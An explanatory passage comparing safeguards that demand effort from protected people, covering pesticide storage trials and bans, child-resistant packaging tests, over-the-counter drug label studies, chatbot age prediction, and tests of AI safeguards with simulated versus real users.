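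### A locked box and a ban

Suicide prevention in rural Asia is one of the few areas where a protective device that people must use can be compared with removal of the hazard. Many suicides there are by pesticide poisoning, and the World Health Organization and the pesticide industry both promoted locking pesticides away at home.

Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, tested lockable containers in 180 villages in Sri Lanka. In a randomly chosen half, they gave containers to more than 20,000 households, 95% of those eligible. Over three years they recorded 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in those villages and 641 in the others, which had about as many people. The rate was 7% lower with the containers, but the margin of error ran from 20% lower to 8% higher, so the containers may have had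 no effect.

Pearson and colleagues call storage "a very active form of prevention", because families must lock up after every use, hide the key and replace broken locks for the rest of their lives. After three years, 53% of surveyed households in the villages with containers locked pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% elsewhere. People giving up can't be the whole explanation for the containers' results, because many households no longer stored any pesticide, and about 87% of those that did still locked it away at least sometimes. The containers also did no better in the first year than in the third. Households that used the locks only sometimes may have left pesticides unlocked on the days that mattered, and a lock does little when the person at risk knows where the key is.

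Sri Lanka also phased out three highly toxic pesticides between 2008 and 2011. According to *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015. Suicides by other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, so the total fell by about a fifth. The bans were taking effect in both groups of villages during Pearson's trial, so the trial measured the effect of locked storage beyond that of the bans.

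Studies of bans in other places mostly point the same way. The table's figures for China, India and Taiwan come from *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025), those for South Korea from *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and those for Bangladesh from *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh*. The rows are only roughly comparable, because some studies compared the years before and after a ban and others compared deaths with the earlier trend.

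| Place | Pesticide suicides | All suicides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sri Lanka | −50% | −21% |
| China | −61% | −45% |
| India, national ban | −37% | −10% |
| Kerala, an Indian state | −48% | +3% |
| Taiwan | −44% | −7% |
| Bangladesh | −65% | −25% (all unnatural deaths) |
| South Korea | −67% | No change in the monthly average |

South Korea shows how uncertain a single row can be. Pesticide suicides fell from 244 a month before the ban to 81 after it, but they were already falling. After allowing for that, Kim and colleagues estimated that the ban reduced them by 48%, with a margin of error wide enough that it may have had no effect. Suicides by all methods averaged 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 after. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that people had switched methods, because the rise in the most likely alternative began more than three years before the ban. The total doesn't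 show a benefit from the ban, though something else may have pushed it up.

The case for pesticide bans rests more on the pattern across countries than on any one study. All nine studies that Rubbo and colleagues reviewed found fewer pesticide suicides after a ban, by 28% to 92%, though only one had a low risk of bias throughout. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* describes a review in which 19 of 23 studies found declines, and which concluded that bans worked better than licensing requirements. Most of the reviews that paper covers on this subject were of critically low quality.

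The trial and the studies of bans also measured different outcomes. Pearson and colleagues counted every case of self-poisoning, of which only a small share were fatal, while the studies of bans counted deaths. A ban can save lives even if just as many people harm themselves, because the products left on the market are less dangerous, but locked storage had to stop the act itself. The trial results therefore can't be used to estimate how many deaths a ban would prevent among the same households. Bans also seem to have helped where the need was greatest. In South Korea, deaths fell most among people aged 65 and over, and in China, bans reversed a rise in the less urban areas.

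### Parental controls and age prediction

Like the locked container, a parental control on a chatbot requires someone to learn that it exists, set it up and keep it working while a teenager looks for ways around it. OpenAI added such controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and child link their accounts, the parent can change what the chatbot does. A parent who has no account, or who relies on the child to work the phone, gets little from these controls.

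Even when parental controls are well known, few parents may use them. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Evan Spiegel, who runs the messaging app Snapchat, said that about 400,000 of its 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Some of the other parents may have had no objection to what their children were doing, but it is hard to believe that all of them had checked.

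Protection that seems automatic can also depend on a parent. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion chatbot services about July to September 2025. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that none had robust age checks. They relied on the age users entered at sign-up, the app stores' age ratings, or both. Apple's store checked ages only if a parent had switched on parental controls, so a child without those controls could download an app rated for adults. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 5% had at some point used an AI companion or assistant app meant for adults.

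Age prediction can protect minors without requiring a parent to act. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as how long an account had existed and when its owner used it. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get extra restrictions, and an adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

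Errors of this kind add up even when the software is good. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software catches 90 of them while mistaking 5% of the adults for children. It then restricts 45 adults, a third of everyone it restricts. If the company adjusts it to catch 98 children and the error rate among adults rises to 15%, it restricts 135 adults. Those eight extra children cost 90 more adults their access. (The numbers are invented, but any method that estimates age faces a trade-off of this sort.)

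To get the restriction lifted, an adult mistaken for a child must notice it, work out its cause, have a working camera and be willing to send a stranger a selfie. Adults who give up remain restricted, and the company's records still list them as children. A company that estimated its error rate from completed selfie checks would therefore miss the adults who found the check hardest. The woman with the shared phone could easily be one of them. If the children in her household did their homework on her account, her use would look like a child's, and the software would have misread the phone much as the benefits agency did.

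California's Adam's Law reduces the demand on parents by setting time limits by default, so only a parent who wants to loosen them has to learn how. The operator still needs some way to know which users are children.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Privacy research offers a rough measure of how often the protected person could have done anything. Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, collected 257 incidents from 2024 news reports in the United States, Britain and Australia. In most, someone used the technology to cause harm, as a stalker does with a tracking device, or for an inherently harmful purpose, such as mass surveillance. They set those aside and examined whether any remedy could have prevented the harm in the remaining 94 while still letting people use the system for its purpose.

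At least one remedy would have prevented the harm completely in 59 of the 94 cases, and at least one would or might have helped in 85. Remedies were more often available to the operator than to the user, and the steps users could take applied in only a minority of cases. For example, an insurer raised drivers' premiums because an app had sold records of how they drove. The app's operator could have prevented this by not selling the records. Other people were harmed through systems they had never used, as when a relative's upload to an ancestry site led the police to them, and no setting on their own phones would have helped.

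Users often have to give something up to protect themselves. Veitch and colleagues suggest that passengers could turn off Wi-Fi to stop a light rail network from logging their phones, but then they would have no Wi-Fi for the journey. The operator could instead stop logging the phones. In general, remedies restricted whoever had to apply them, which helps explain why operators had not adopted theirs. There were also fewer options once the researchers treated the operator's profit as something to preserve.

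These counts are probably too high. A remedy counted if two of the three privacy specialists judging a case found it plausible, and it only had to be possible in the near future. News reports also favour unusual cases. The comparison between users and operators is more reliable than the totals because the specialists applied the same lenient standard to both.

### What a default takes away

A default puts the developer's judgement in place of the user's, which is the main reason for calling it paternalistic. How serious that is depends on whom the default restricts. A rule against selling driving records restricts the app, and few drivers would feel that it had taken a decision away from them. An age limit restricts the user directly, and a 17-year-old who wants to keep talking to a chatbot has a real complaint. Developers can let adults change a default, but if the setting is buried several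 menus deep, only people who are good at navigating software can use it.

Protection by default also wrongly restricts some adults. Most will get past an age check, just as most can open a child-resistant cap, but some can't. Even a justified restriction takes away something useful. Of the Australian children who had used an AI companion or assistant, a third had asked one about their physical health and a fifth about their mental health. Some of the answers were surely poor, but a child who is afraid to ask a parent may have nobody else to ask if the AI refuses.

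The regulator's questions led to restrictions much blunter than age prediction. Character.AI, the most popular of the four services among children, introduced age checks and ended chat for Australians under 18. Chub AI blocked the whole country, including adults. Chai ended free access in Australia, which keeps out adults who can't afford to pay as well as children. Before it left, Chub AI had told Australians who looked for certain companions to use a VPN, which hides a user's location. Anyone who followed that advice could get past the block, so this default mostly restrains people who don't know how to evade it.

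A narrower default would limit what a chatbot does without blocking anyone from using it. New York's new limits on flattery mostly take this approach, so a child can still ask about a rash. But it is far easier for a company to check whether it has blocked a country than to check whether its chatbot was too flattering.

### Knowing whom to protect

To protect only vulnerable people, an operator first has to find them, and that can harm them. Some American schools install software on pupils' devices that scans what they type and alerts staff to signs of danger. Veitch and colleagues point out that these alerts can bring pupils into needless contact with the police. They suggest that software could block harmful websites instead, which requires no judgement about any pupil. But blocking wouldn't alert staff to a pupil who writes in a school essay that she wants to die, and a head teacher who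 had once acted on such an alert would be reluctant to give up the scanning.

Age prediction raises the same difficulty in a milder form, since the software has to study everyone's habits to find the children. An operator can avoid this by protecting all users, but that restricts people who don't need the protection. It is the better choice when users lose little by it, as with a ban on selling their data, but a bad one when the protection takes away something that most people want.

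Protecting one person's privacy can make another person less safe. Tracking tags help people find lost keys, and stalkers also hide them in victims' bags. Regularly changing a tag's signal protects its owner from being tracked, but also makes it harder for a victim's phone to recognise that the same tag has been nearby all day.

The people who choose defaults usually live differently from the people affected by them. Consulting those affected would help, but it isn't enough. Pearson and colleagues spent four years on pilot work and discussed the container's design with farming communities, and almost every eligible household accepted one. They had to count cases to learn that the container didn't reduce poisonings.

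### When the work moves to someone else

A default can be effortless for the protected person because somebody else does the work. Healthier snacks in a school vending machine require almost nothing of pupils, but the head must agree to the change and the contractor must stock the machine. The Cambridge team wanted to classify what such people have to do but gave up because too few studies described it. A pesticide ban likewise relies on inspectors, and on farmers who must control pests some other way. The Bangladeshi study found that the bans there did not reduce farm output, so the burden seems to have been bearable.

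One way to find the hidden work in a safeguard is to ask what happens if each person involved does nothing. If a parent does nothing, Adam's Law still limits a child's time, whereas Apple's earlier age check would not have run. An adult mistaken for a minor stays restricted unless she acts. If a benefits agency's software recognises shared phones, the woman keeps her money without anyone having to act.

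If the agency instead requires a caseworker to confirm every decision before payments stop, the woman no longer has to appeal, but she depends on someone who may have 80 other files that day and a score that already suggests the answer. If he approves the decision without looking, she has to appeal after all. In Michigan, human investigators failed to catch many wrong fraud findings. Payments could instead continue until the caseworker has spoken to her, so that his delay would cost the agency money without reducing her income.

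## How medicines and packaging are tested on the people they must protect

Pearson's team counted poisonings for three years before it learned that the locked pesticide containers did little or nothing to prevent them. In some industries, a company has to find out whether a safeguard works before it sells the product. An American firm that packs naproxen, a common painkiller, must use bottles that most small children can't open but most older adults can. A firm that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter usually has to show that ordinary buyers, including some who read poorly, can tell whether the drug is right for them.

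### The same bottle for a child and a grandparent

A child-resistant cap protects a child without the child having to do anything, but every adult in the house has to be able to open it, so the US test uses a panel of children and a panel of adults. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for the rules, which are in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

Children aged 42 to 51 months try the package in pairs, somewhere familiar such as their nursery school. A tester hands each child a package and asks them to open it. After five minutes the tester opens another one in front of them without explaining how, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. To pass, according to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children for the first five minutes and at least 80% for the full ten.

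The number of children tested depends on how clear the result is. A package passes after 50 children if no more than three open it within five minutes and no more than five within ten minutes. It fails if at least 11 open it within five minutes or at least 15 within ten. If the result falls in between, another 50 children are tested, up to a total of 200. A package can therefore pass after 50 children only if no more than 10% open it within ten minutes, but the limit rises to 20% (40 children) if all 200 are tested.

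The adult panel has 100 people aged 50 to 70. Half are 60 or over, and 70% are women. They get only the instructions printed on the package. Each has five minutes to open and close one package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one, and 90% must manage both.

Until 1995, the adults who tested child-resistant packaging were aged 18 to 45, according to CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995). Adults had complained since the 1970s that the packages were too hard to open, according to Packaging World's *Elder-Friendly Rules May Eliminate Some Child-Resistant Packages*. In the Federal Register (1994), the Commission explained that it had developed the old requirements before such packaging was common, so it had no experience of real use. The change in age range also matters to children, because a grandfather who struggles with a cap every morning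 may start leaving it off, and the cap then no longer protects them.

Sometimes nobody can tell by looking whether an adult has closed a package properly, so the Commission's staff give the closed packages to children. Suppose 95 of 100 adults seem to succeed, and children open 25 of those 95 packages. Under the rules, 19 of those openings (a fifth of the 95) are allowed, and the other six count as adult failures. The package scores 89% and fails, although it would have scored 95% without the children's test.

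The adult panel is fitter than the population it represents. It stops at age 70 and leaves out people with a disability that would interfere with the test, as well as anyone who can't read the consent form, for example because they are illiterate. If someone can't open the package in five minutes and can't open two ordinary caps either, the tester replaces them. This last exclusion makes some sense, since the test is meant to measure the difficulty that child resistance adds. But a woman with severe arthritis still can't get at her pills. US law lets her ask the pharmacist for an ordinary cap, though that helps only if she knows she can ask.

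### Understanding, choosing and using a medicine

When a drug moves from prescription to over-the-counter sale, buyers must rely on the label for some of the guidance a doctor would have given. Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Seeks Relaxed FDA Oversight to Move Drugs to Over Counter* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drugmakers to submit three kinds of study. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, a research review, describes what each one measures.

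| Study | What participants do | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label comprehension | Answer questions with the label in front of them, often about invented people | Whether they understand the label |
| Self-selection | Decide whether the drug is right for them, given their own health | Whether the right people choose it |
| Actual use | Get the drug and take it without supervision, often for months | Whether they use it correctly |

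The FDA warns that the results of a comprehension study do not predict what people do with a drug, and that people who choose a drug correctly may not use it correctly. Much the same distinction applies to the stages of a warning.

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) includes a sample question about whether John, who has diabetes, may take the drug. The interviewer then asks why, because someone guessing between "okay" and "not okay" would be right half the time. The FDA also advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick it for sounding responsible.

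The FDA guidance asks companies to enrol people with low literacy in the proportion found among US adults, and enough of them to analyse separately. Researchers should test reading skill directly, because years of schooling are a poor guide to it. An interviewer can read the questions aloud, so that people who understood the label don't fail because they couldn't read the questions. The FDA wants interviewers to follow a script so that they don't nudge participants towards the right answer.

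Companies should also decide before the study which messages matter most and what share of people must understand each one. The target depends on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A result meets the target only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data, is above it. For a target of 90%, that takes 96 correct answers from 100 participants, or about 920 from 1,000. The packaging rules make no such allowance for chance, so 90 adults out of 100 is enough to pass.

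For the second kind of study, FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts participants into four groups:

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to take it | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
| Chose not to take it | C (wrong) | D (correct) |

A company could report the share of all participants who chose correctly, the share of people choosing the drug who were suitable for it, or the share of unsuitable people who declined it. These figures can differ greatly, so the company has to decide in advance which one to use and which excuses to accept for a wrong choice. One acceptable excuse might cover a 54-year-old who chooses a drug meant for people over 55, knows the limit, and has a birthday next month.

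Researchers should ask about medical history only after participants have decided whether a medicine is right for them, because the questions would remind them what to consider. The FDA does not accept willingness to buy as a substitute for a correct decision, since someone may decline because of the price or buy for a relative.

### The long attempt to sell a statin

The statin lovastatin lowers cholesterol and helps prevent heart attacks. Merck tried three times to win approval to sell it without a prescription. FDA advisers rejected the request in 2000, then voted against it 20 to 3 in 2005 and 10 to 2 in December 2007.

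The last version of Merck's plan to sell a cholesterol-lowering drug without a prescription was for men of 45 and over and women of 55 and over with moderately raised LDL ("bad") cholesterol and one other risk factor for heart disease. People can't feel their cholesterol level, so buyers would have to know their number. In one of Merck's early studies, 1,149 people reported a figure between 190 and 250, and testing showed that 30.5% of them were wrong, according to *Testimony on Problems with Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Cholesterol-Lowering Drugs* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the sale. People who had their number wrong could understand the label and still choose wrongly.

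For the 2007 application to sell lovastatin over the counter, Merck redesigned the label and tested it on more than 1,400 people in a mock shop with a pharmacist on hand. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* reports that about 72% chose correctly. Of the 662 people who saw one version of the label, 439 correctly decided against the drug and only 34 correctly decided to take it. A label that told everyone not to take the drug would have been right for at least those 439, or 66%.

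Wolfe's *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* quotes an FDA reviewer's analysis, which found that three-quarters of the people who decided to buy the drug were unsuitable for it. Some had too little risk of heart disease to benefit, and others had already had a heart attack or stroke and needed a doctor's care. The analysis counted decisions to buy, which the FDA later called unreliable, and Wolfe spoke for the advocacy group Public Citizen, but the low number of people who took the drug correctly supports the same conclusion.

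An earlier study shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *A Consumer Use Study of Over-the-Counter Lovastatin (CUSTOM)*, 3,316 people considered the drug in shop-like settings and 1,061 took it. The researchers judged 84% of the first decisions appropriate. But 68% of the participants never took a tablet, and if all of them were right not to, only half of the takers needed to be right to reach 84%. According to an FDA review of the same study, cited by Wolfe, only 14% initially chose correctly by the label without a doctor stepping in.

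Some people may also have gone wrong because they misunderstood the label. FDA staff doubted that enough people understood it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication*. Thomas Pickering, a cardiologist on the panel who voted for approval, argued that many people who should take statins weren't taking them, and that these drugs are very safe. Refusing approval because of a strict label test would not help those people.

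Later trials left much less to the buyer's judgement. Customers answer questions in a web app, which blocks anyone who doesn't qualify. An early trial of the app had 500 participants, 83 of them with limited literacy, according to Cardiovascular Business. The latest, TACTiC, enrolled 1,196. Cleveland Clinic (2024), which led it, reports that the app's result matched a clinician's for more than 90% of them. Of those who took the statin for six months, 98% used it correctly, and their LDL cholesterol fell by 35%.

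This is a far better result than any label achieved, but it is weak evidence about people who read with difficulty. They made up 4.1% of the participants, or about 49 people, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024). Even if 44 of those 49 had matched the clinician, the true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 96%. The trial also excluded people with no way to use a web app. The drug's maker ran it with a single group, according to AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, so it doesn't show how the same people would have done with a printed label.

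An FDA rule that took effect in May 2025 lets a company sell a drug without a prescription if buyers must do something beyond reading the label, such as completing a questionnaire in an app. The company first has to show that an ordinary label would not be enough, according to Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step*. FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) reports that the rule had not increased the number of non-prescription drugs by December 2025.

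### Fifteen users of each kind

Device regulators generally expect the maker of a drug pump to watch nurses use it, rather than assume they will check the dial as instructed. In this process, called human-factors validation, the maker lists the tasks in which a mistake could seriously hurt someone, then watches people attempt them with the finished device in realistic conditions. If real users would get training, the participants get the same training, then a break before the test, because people forget.

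The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. For a home insulin pump, those groups might be adult patients, parents of diabetic children, and nurses. Testing nurses can't replace testing parents, who may have to use the pump at night when they are half asleep.

The number 15 comes largely from an experiment that Laura Faulkner, a usability researcher, published in 2003. She had 60 people use the same software, recorded every problem they ran into, and then drew smaller groups from them at random. Groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, but one group found only 55%. Every group of 15 found at least 90%.

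Her percentages are shares of the problems that 60 people ran into, so they leave out rarer ones. A fault that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of showing up at least once among 15 people, but one that affects one in a hundred has only a 14% chance. If all 15 make no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the maker would need to test about 300 people and see no mistakes.

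A panel of 15 can reveal faults but is too small to measure well how often they happen, so the FDA doesn't set a required success rate. The maker has to explain the cause of each serious mistake and either change the design or justify the remaining risk. This suits a device with a few dangerous steps, but it would work less well for a notice to a million people, where what matters is the share of people it protects.

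### What other safeguards can borrow

All these methods are weakest at defining the population at risk, which testers must do before recruiting anyone. The cap test leaves out people who can't read, though they too may have grandchildren whom the caps must protect. The drug guidance lets companies leave out people who can't read English, though they can still buy the drug. Recruitment then misses more people. *Interest in Continued Use After Participation in a Study*, a survey of people who had tried a non-prescription contraceptive pill, acknowledges that those without health care may never hear of a trial.

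The pass mark has to be set before the results are known, because almost any result looks acceptable to the people who paid for the product. It should be based on what people do. CPSC's testers ask older adults whether a package was easy or hard to open, but the answer doesn't affect whether the package passes. Each group tested needs its own result, and enough members for that result to be meaningful.

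Wrongful restriction needs a separate test with its own pass mark, as there is for the cap. It is tested less carefully in the drug studies. Pickering's concern is Group C in the FDA's table, the suitable people whom the label puts off, but none of the FDA's three example measures isolates that group.

These tests are slow and expensive. Kenvue, which makes many non-prescription medicines, told the FDA that long exchanges over the format and wording of labels can add years to a programme. In April 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, called the demand that every such pill have a study of whether people can follow the instructions "just not common sense," according to MedBen. He may be right about pills much like those already on the shelf. One remedy is to share the work, as the FDA did when it arranged for researchers to test a model label for a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.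 Companies could then add their own details and skip much of the testing, according to omb.report's *OMB approval memo*.

The methods also assume that the product does not change. A bottle cap that passed last year is the same cap today, and the rules require it to keep working through the usual number of openings. But a web app can change overnight, and a chatbot's developer may replace its model several times a year, so a test result can be out of date before it is published. The tests also do not fully reproduce the conditions in a shop. Participants have the label in hand, good light and plenty of time, while shoppers often overlook the required information, as Liu, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized labeling*.

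These tests have force mainly because someone can refuse the product. Before the FDA's advisers voted in 2007, a Merck spokesperson told the *Chicago Tribune* that the company's studies showed "overwhelmingly favorable results." The advisers looked at the same studies and voted 11 to 2 that the studies did not show buyers could choose correctly. Without that vote, the company's interpretation would have stood.

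## How to test an AI safeguard with the people it is for

One way to test a chatbot's safeguard is to have another language model play the user. A developer tells the model, for example, to act as a mother whose baby has a fever, and software checks whether the right warning appears. Thousands of these conversations can run overnight. Trying the same warning on real mothers takes months, and some of their babies may really be ill. Researchers disagree about how much a test with simulated users can prove.

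### Simulated users and real ones

The main argument for testing with simulated users is speed. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an Oxford trial that collected its data between August and October 2024. By the time the paper came out, all three language models in the trial had newer successors. A simulated test can run again on the day a developer updates a model. Simulation is also safer. Transluce could stage tens of thousands of conversations with suicidal users because the users were simulated.

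Supporters of human testing reply that safeguards often fail because of what users do, which a language model can't reliably predict. A model simulating a benefits claimant doesn't run out of data credit or risk losing a pension.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely simulated users match real people. In the study, 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop on 165 tasks, such as cancelling a flight, and 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same AI agent serving them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with shoppers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *AutoSim* (2026) compares simulated and real users of a conversational search system.

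| What the researchers measured | Real people | Simulated users | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per message | 12.8 | 37.5 | *AutoSim* |
| Messages that are short | 29% | 1% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with polite phrases | 20% | 39% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Tasks the agent completed | 64% | Up to 78% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Failed conversations that went wrong because of the user alone | 62% | 40% | Seshadri and colleagues |

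Many safeguards depend on what the user mentions. A simulated customer tends to open with a name, an email address and an order number, while a real one may write only that she needs help with a return. A simulated mother might report her baby's age, his temperature and that he won't drink, while a real one types "baby hot". If the chatbot's warning depends on the word "drink", only the simulated mother will see it.

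The last row of the table matters most for a developer deciding what to fix. The agent alone was at fault in about half of the simulated failures, compared with a quarter of the failures with real people. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and miss the misunderstandings that caused most of the failures with real people. These figures come from 45 simulated and 45 real failed conversations, which the researchers classified by hand.

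Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent did better with American participants than with simulated users on the hardest tasks, and worse on moderately difficult ones. Changing only the model that played the user shifted the agent's score by up to nine percentage points.

The errors also differ between groups. The agent completed 51% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 12 points for the white speakers and 20 for the Black speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in completed tasks was 19 points, although only 22 older Black speakers took part. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 44% and 46%, too close to the rate for young Americans to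 distinguish in this study.

Telling the simulator to act like a member of a particular group may not help. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four language models to answer surveys as people with given characteristics. The models produced differences between groups that real respondents did not show. A developer who asks a model to play "a rural woman who reads with difficulty" may therefore be testing the safeguard on a stereotype.

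Simulators can be improved, but apparently not by changing their instructions alone. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some features moved closer to human behaviour but the overall match got worse. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users either. In the *AutoSim* experiments, no rewording of the instructions stopped a classifier from telling simulated users from real ones, but changing the model's weights closed the gap between them. Checking how well such a simulator imitates people who read with difficulty would still require real conversations with those people, which few developers have.

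Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulated users to compare many versions of a product, then have people try a smaller set of tasks, some easy and some hard. The developers would then report whether the conclusions hold.

### Telling the judge who the user is

Many tests of chatbots use a language model to score each answer. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, examined what happens when the scoring model knows nothing about the person who asked. The same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. For example, advice to put every spare dollar into paying off a credit card may suit someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone behind on the rent.

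The researchers took common questions about health and money from Reddit, rewrote them so that anyone could have asked them, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on things like debt, isolation, chronic illness and trouble with technology. Each profile listed 14 facts.

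The judge was o3, another OpenAI model. It estimated how likely and how severe any harm from an answer would be, assessed whether the answer contained adequate precautions, and gave a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the answers once without the profile and once with it.

| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
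| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial questions | 5 | About the same |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The two-point drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three chatbots, in both health and finance. A judge given no information about the user seems to rate answers as if the user were fairly secure.

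Real users often say something about themselves, which might lead a chatbot to give safer answers. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and the other used the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile.

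People's choice of facts doesn't explain the remaining gap. For health questions, the professionals' top five facts and the users' top five had an average of 4.5 in common, and using one list or the other made no significant difference. The chatbot was given at most five facts while the judge was given all 14, so the chatbot may have lacked something important. It may also have had the important facts and given them too little weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a safeguard that works only after the user has typed out five facts about her life requires a lot of her.

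The size of the drop is uncertain, because nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. The same judge scored every answer, so a bias in the judge could produce the consistent pattern across chatbots and subjects that the researchers find somewhat reassuring. A model given details of a client's illness and debts might mark down any answer, even one that would not harm her. Doctors and debt advisers could test for this by scoring a sample of the answers with and without the profiles.

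### Medical advice for 1,298 people

In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues gave the chatbot to members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten stories about someone falling ill, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each story, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

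The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two stories, and each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full story | 94.9% | 56.3% |
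| People using the same models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and they were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. Information was lost in both directions between people and the chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out something important, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. The chatbots named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as people did in their final answers.

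The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient. These simulated patients scored higher than people, and their scores varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of story and chatbot, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. A developer who saw ten correct results out of ten would reasonably conclude that the chatbot handled that story, when many real people would still have chosen wrongly. The simulated scores only weakly predicted how well people chose a course of action in each story, and they did not predict how well people named the condition.

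The trial is limited because its participants read about someone else's symptoms for £2.25 and felt neither the pain nor the fear. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. The trial also tested models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too. The comparison group is the part of the design most worth copying, because without it the trial could not have shown whether the chatbots helped.

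None of these studies reached the people with the most at stake. The Oxford participants and Ibrahim's had to speak English and find the studies on Prolific. The shoppers in India and Kenya also came from Prolific and described themselves as at least proficient in English. If simulated users are a poor match for people who write easily, they are probably a worse match for people who don't, but that is an untested guess.

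### Seven steps for a clinic chatbot

Suppose a group of rural clinics offers a chatbot that answers parents' questions by text or voice in the local languages. If a parent describes a sign of serious illness in a young child, such as a fit or a refusal to drink, the chatbot should tell her to go to the clinic now and give her the number of the nurse on duty. The clinics could test this warning as follows.

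1. Name the affected population and the harm. The people at risk are young children in the area, and the harm is that a seriously ill child gets care too late. The children never touch the phone, so the test needs whoever looks after them, including grandmothers who have never used a chatbot. The clinics should also write down the opposite harm, which is that a family spends a day and a week's wages bringing in a child with a cold.
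2. List the safeguard's demands, from noticing the warning to acting on it. The parent needs a charged phone and a signal, perhaps at night. She has to mention the symptom that sets off the warning and understand that "now" doesn't mean the next market bus. She then has to pay for a ride, or persuade the relative who keeps the money. The clinics may need a transport fund as well.
3. Inspect the safeguard on a cheap phone with a weak connection, and by voice. Two members of staff can do this in a day. They might find that the warning loads only after a long answer, that the voice reads it last, or that touching the nurse's number doesn't dial it. They should also try it with no data credit.
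4. Run simulated users to find faults. These should send short, misspelled and incomplete messages in every local language, about mildly ill children as well as seriously ill ones. Nurses should write some of the conversations, and more than one model should play the parents. Each failure is worth investigating. If the simulated parents find no faults, the warning is ready for a test with people, but nobody has yet shown that it works.
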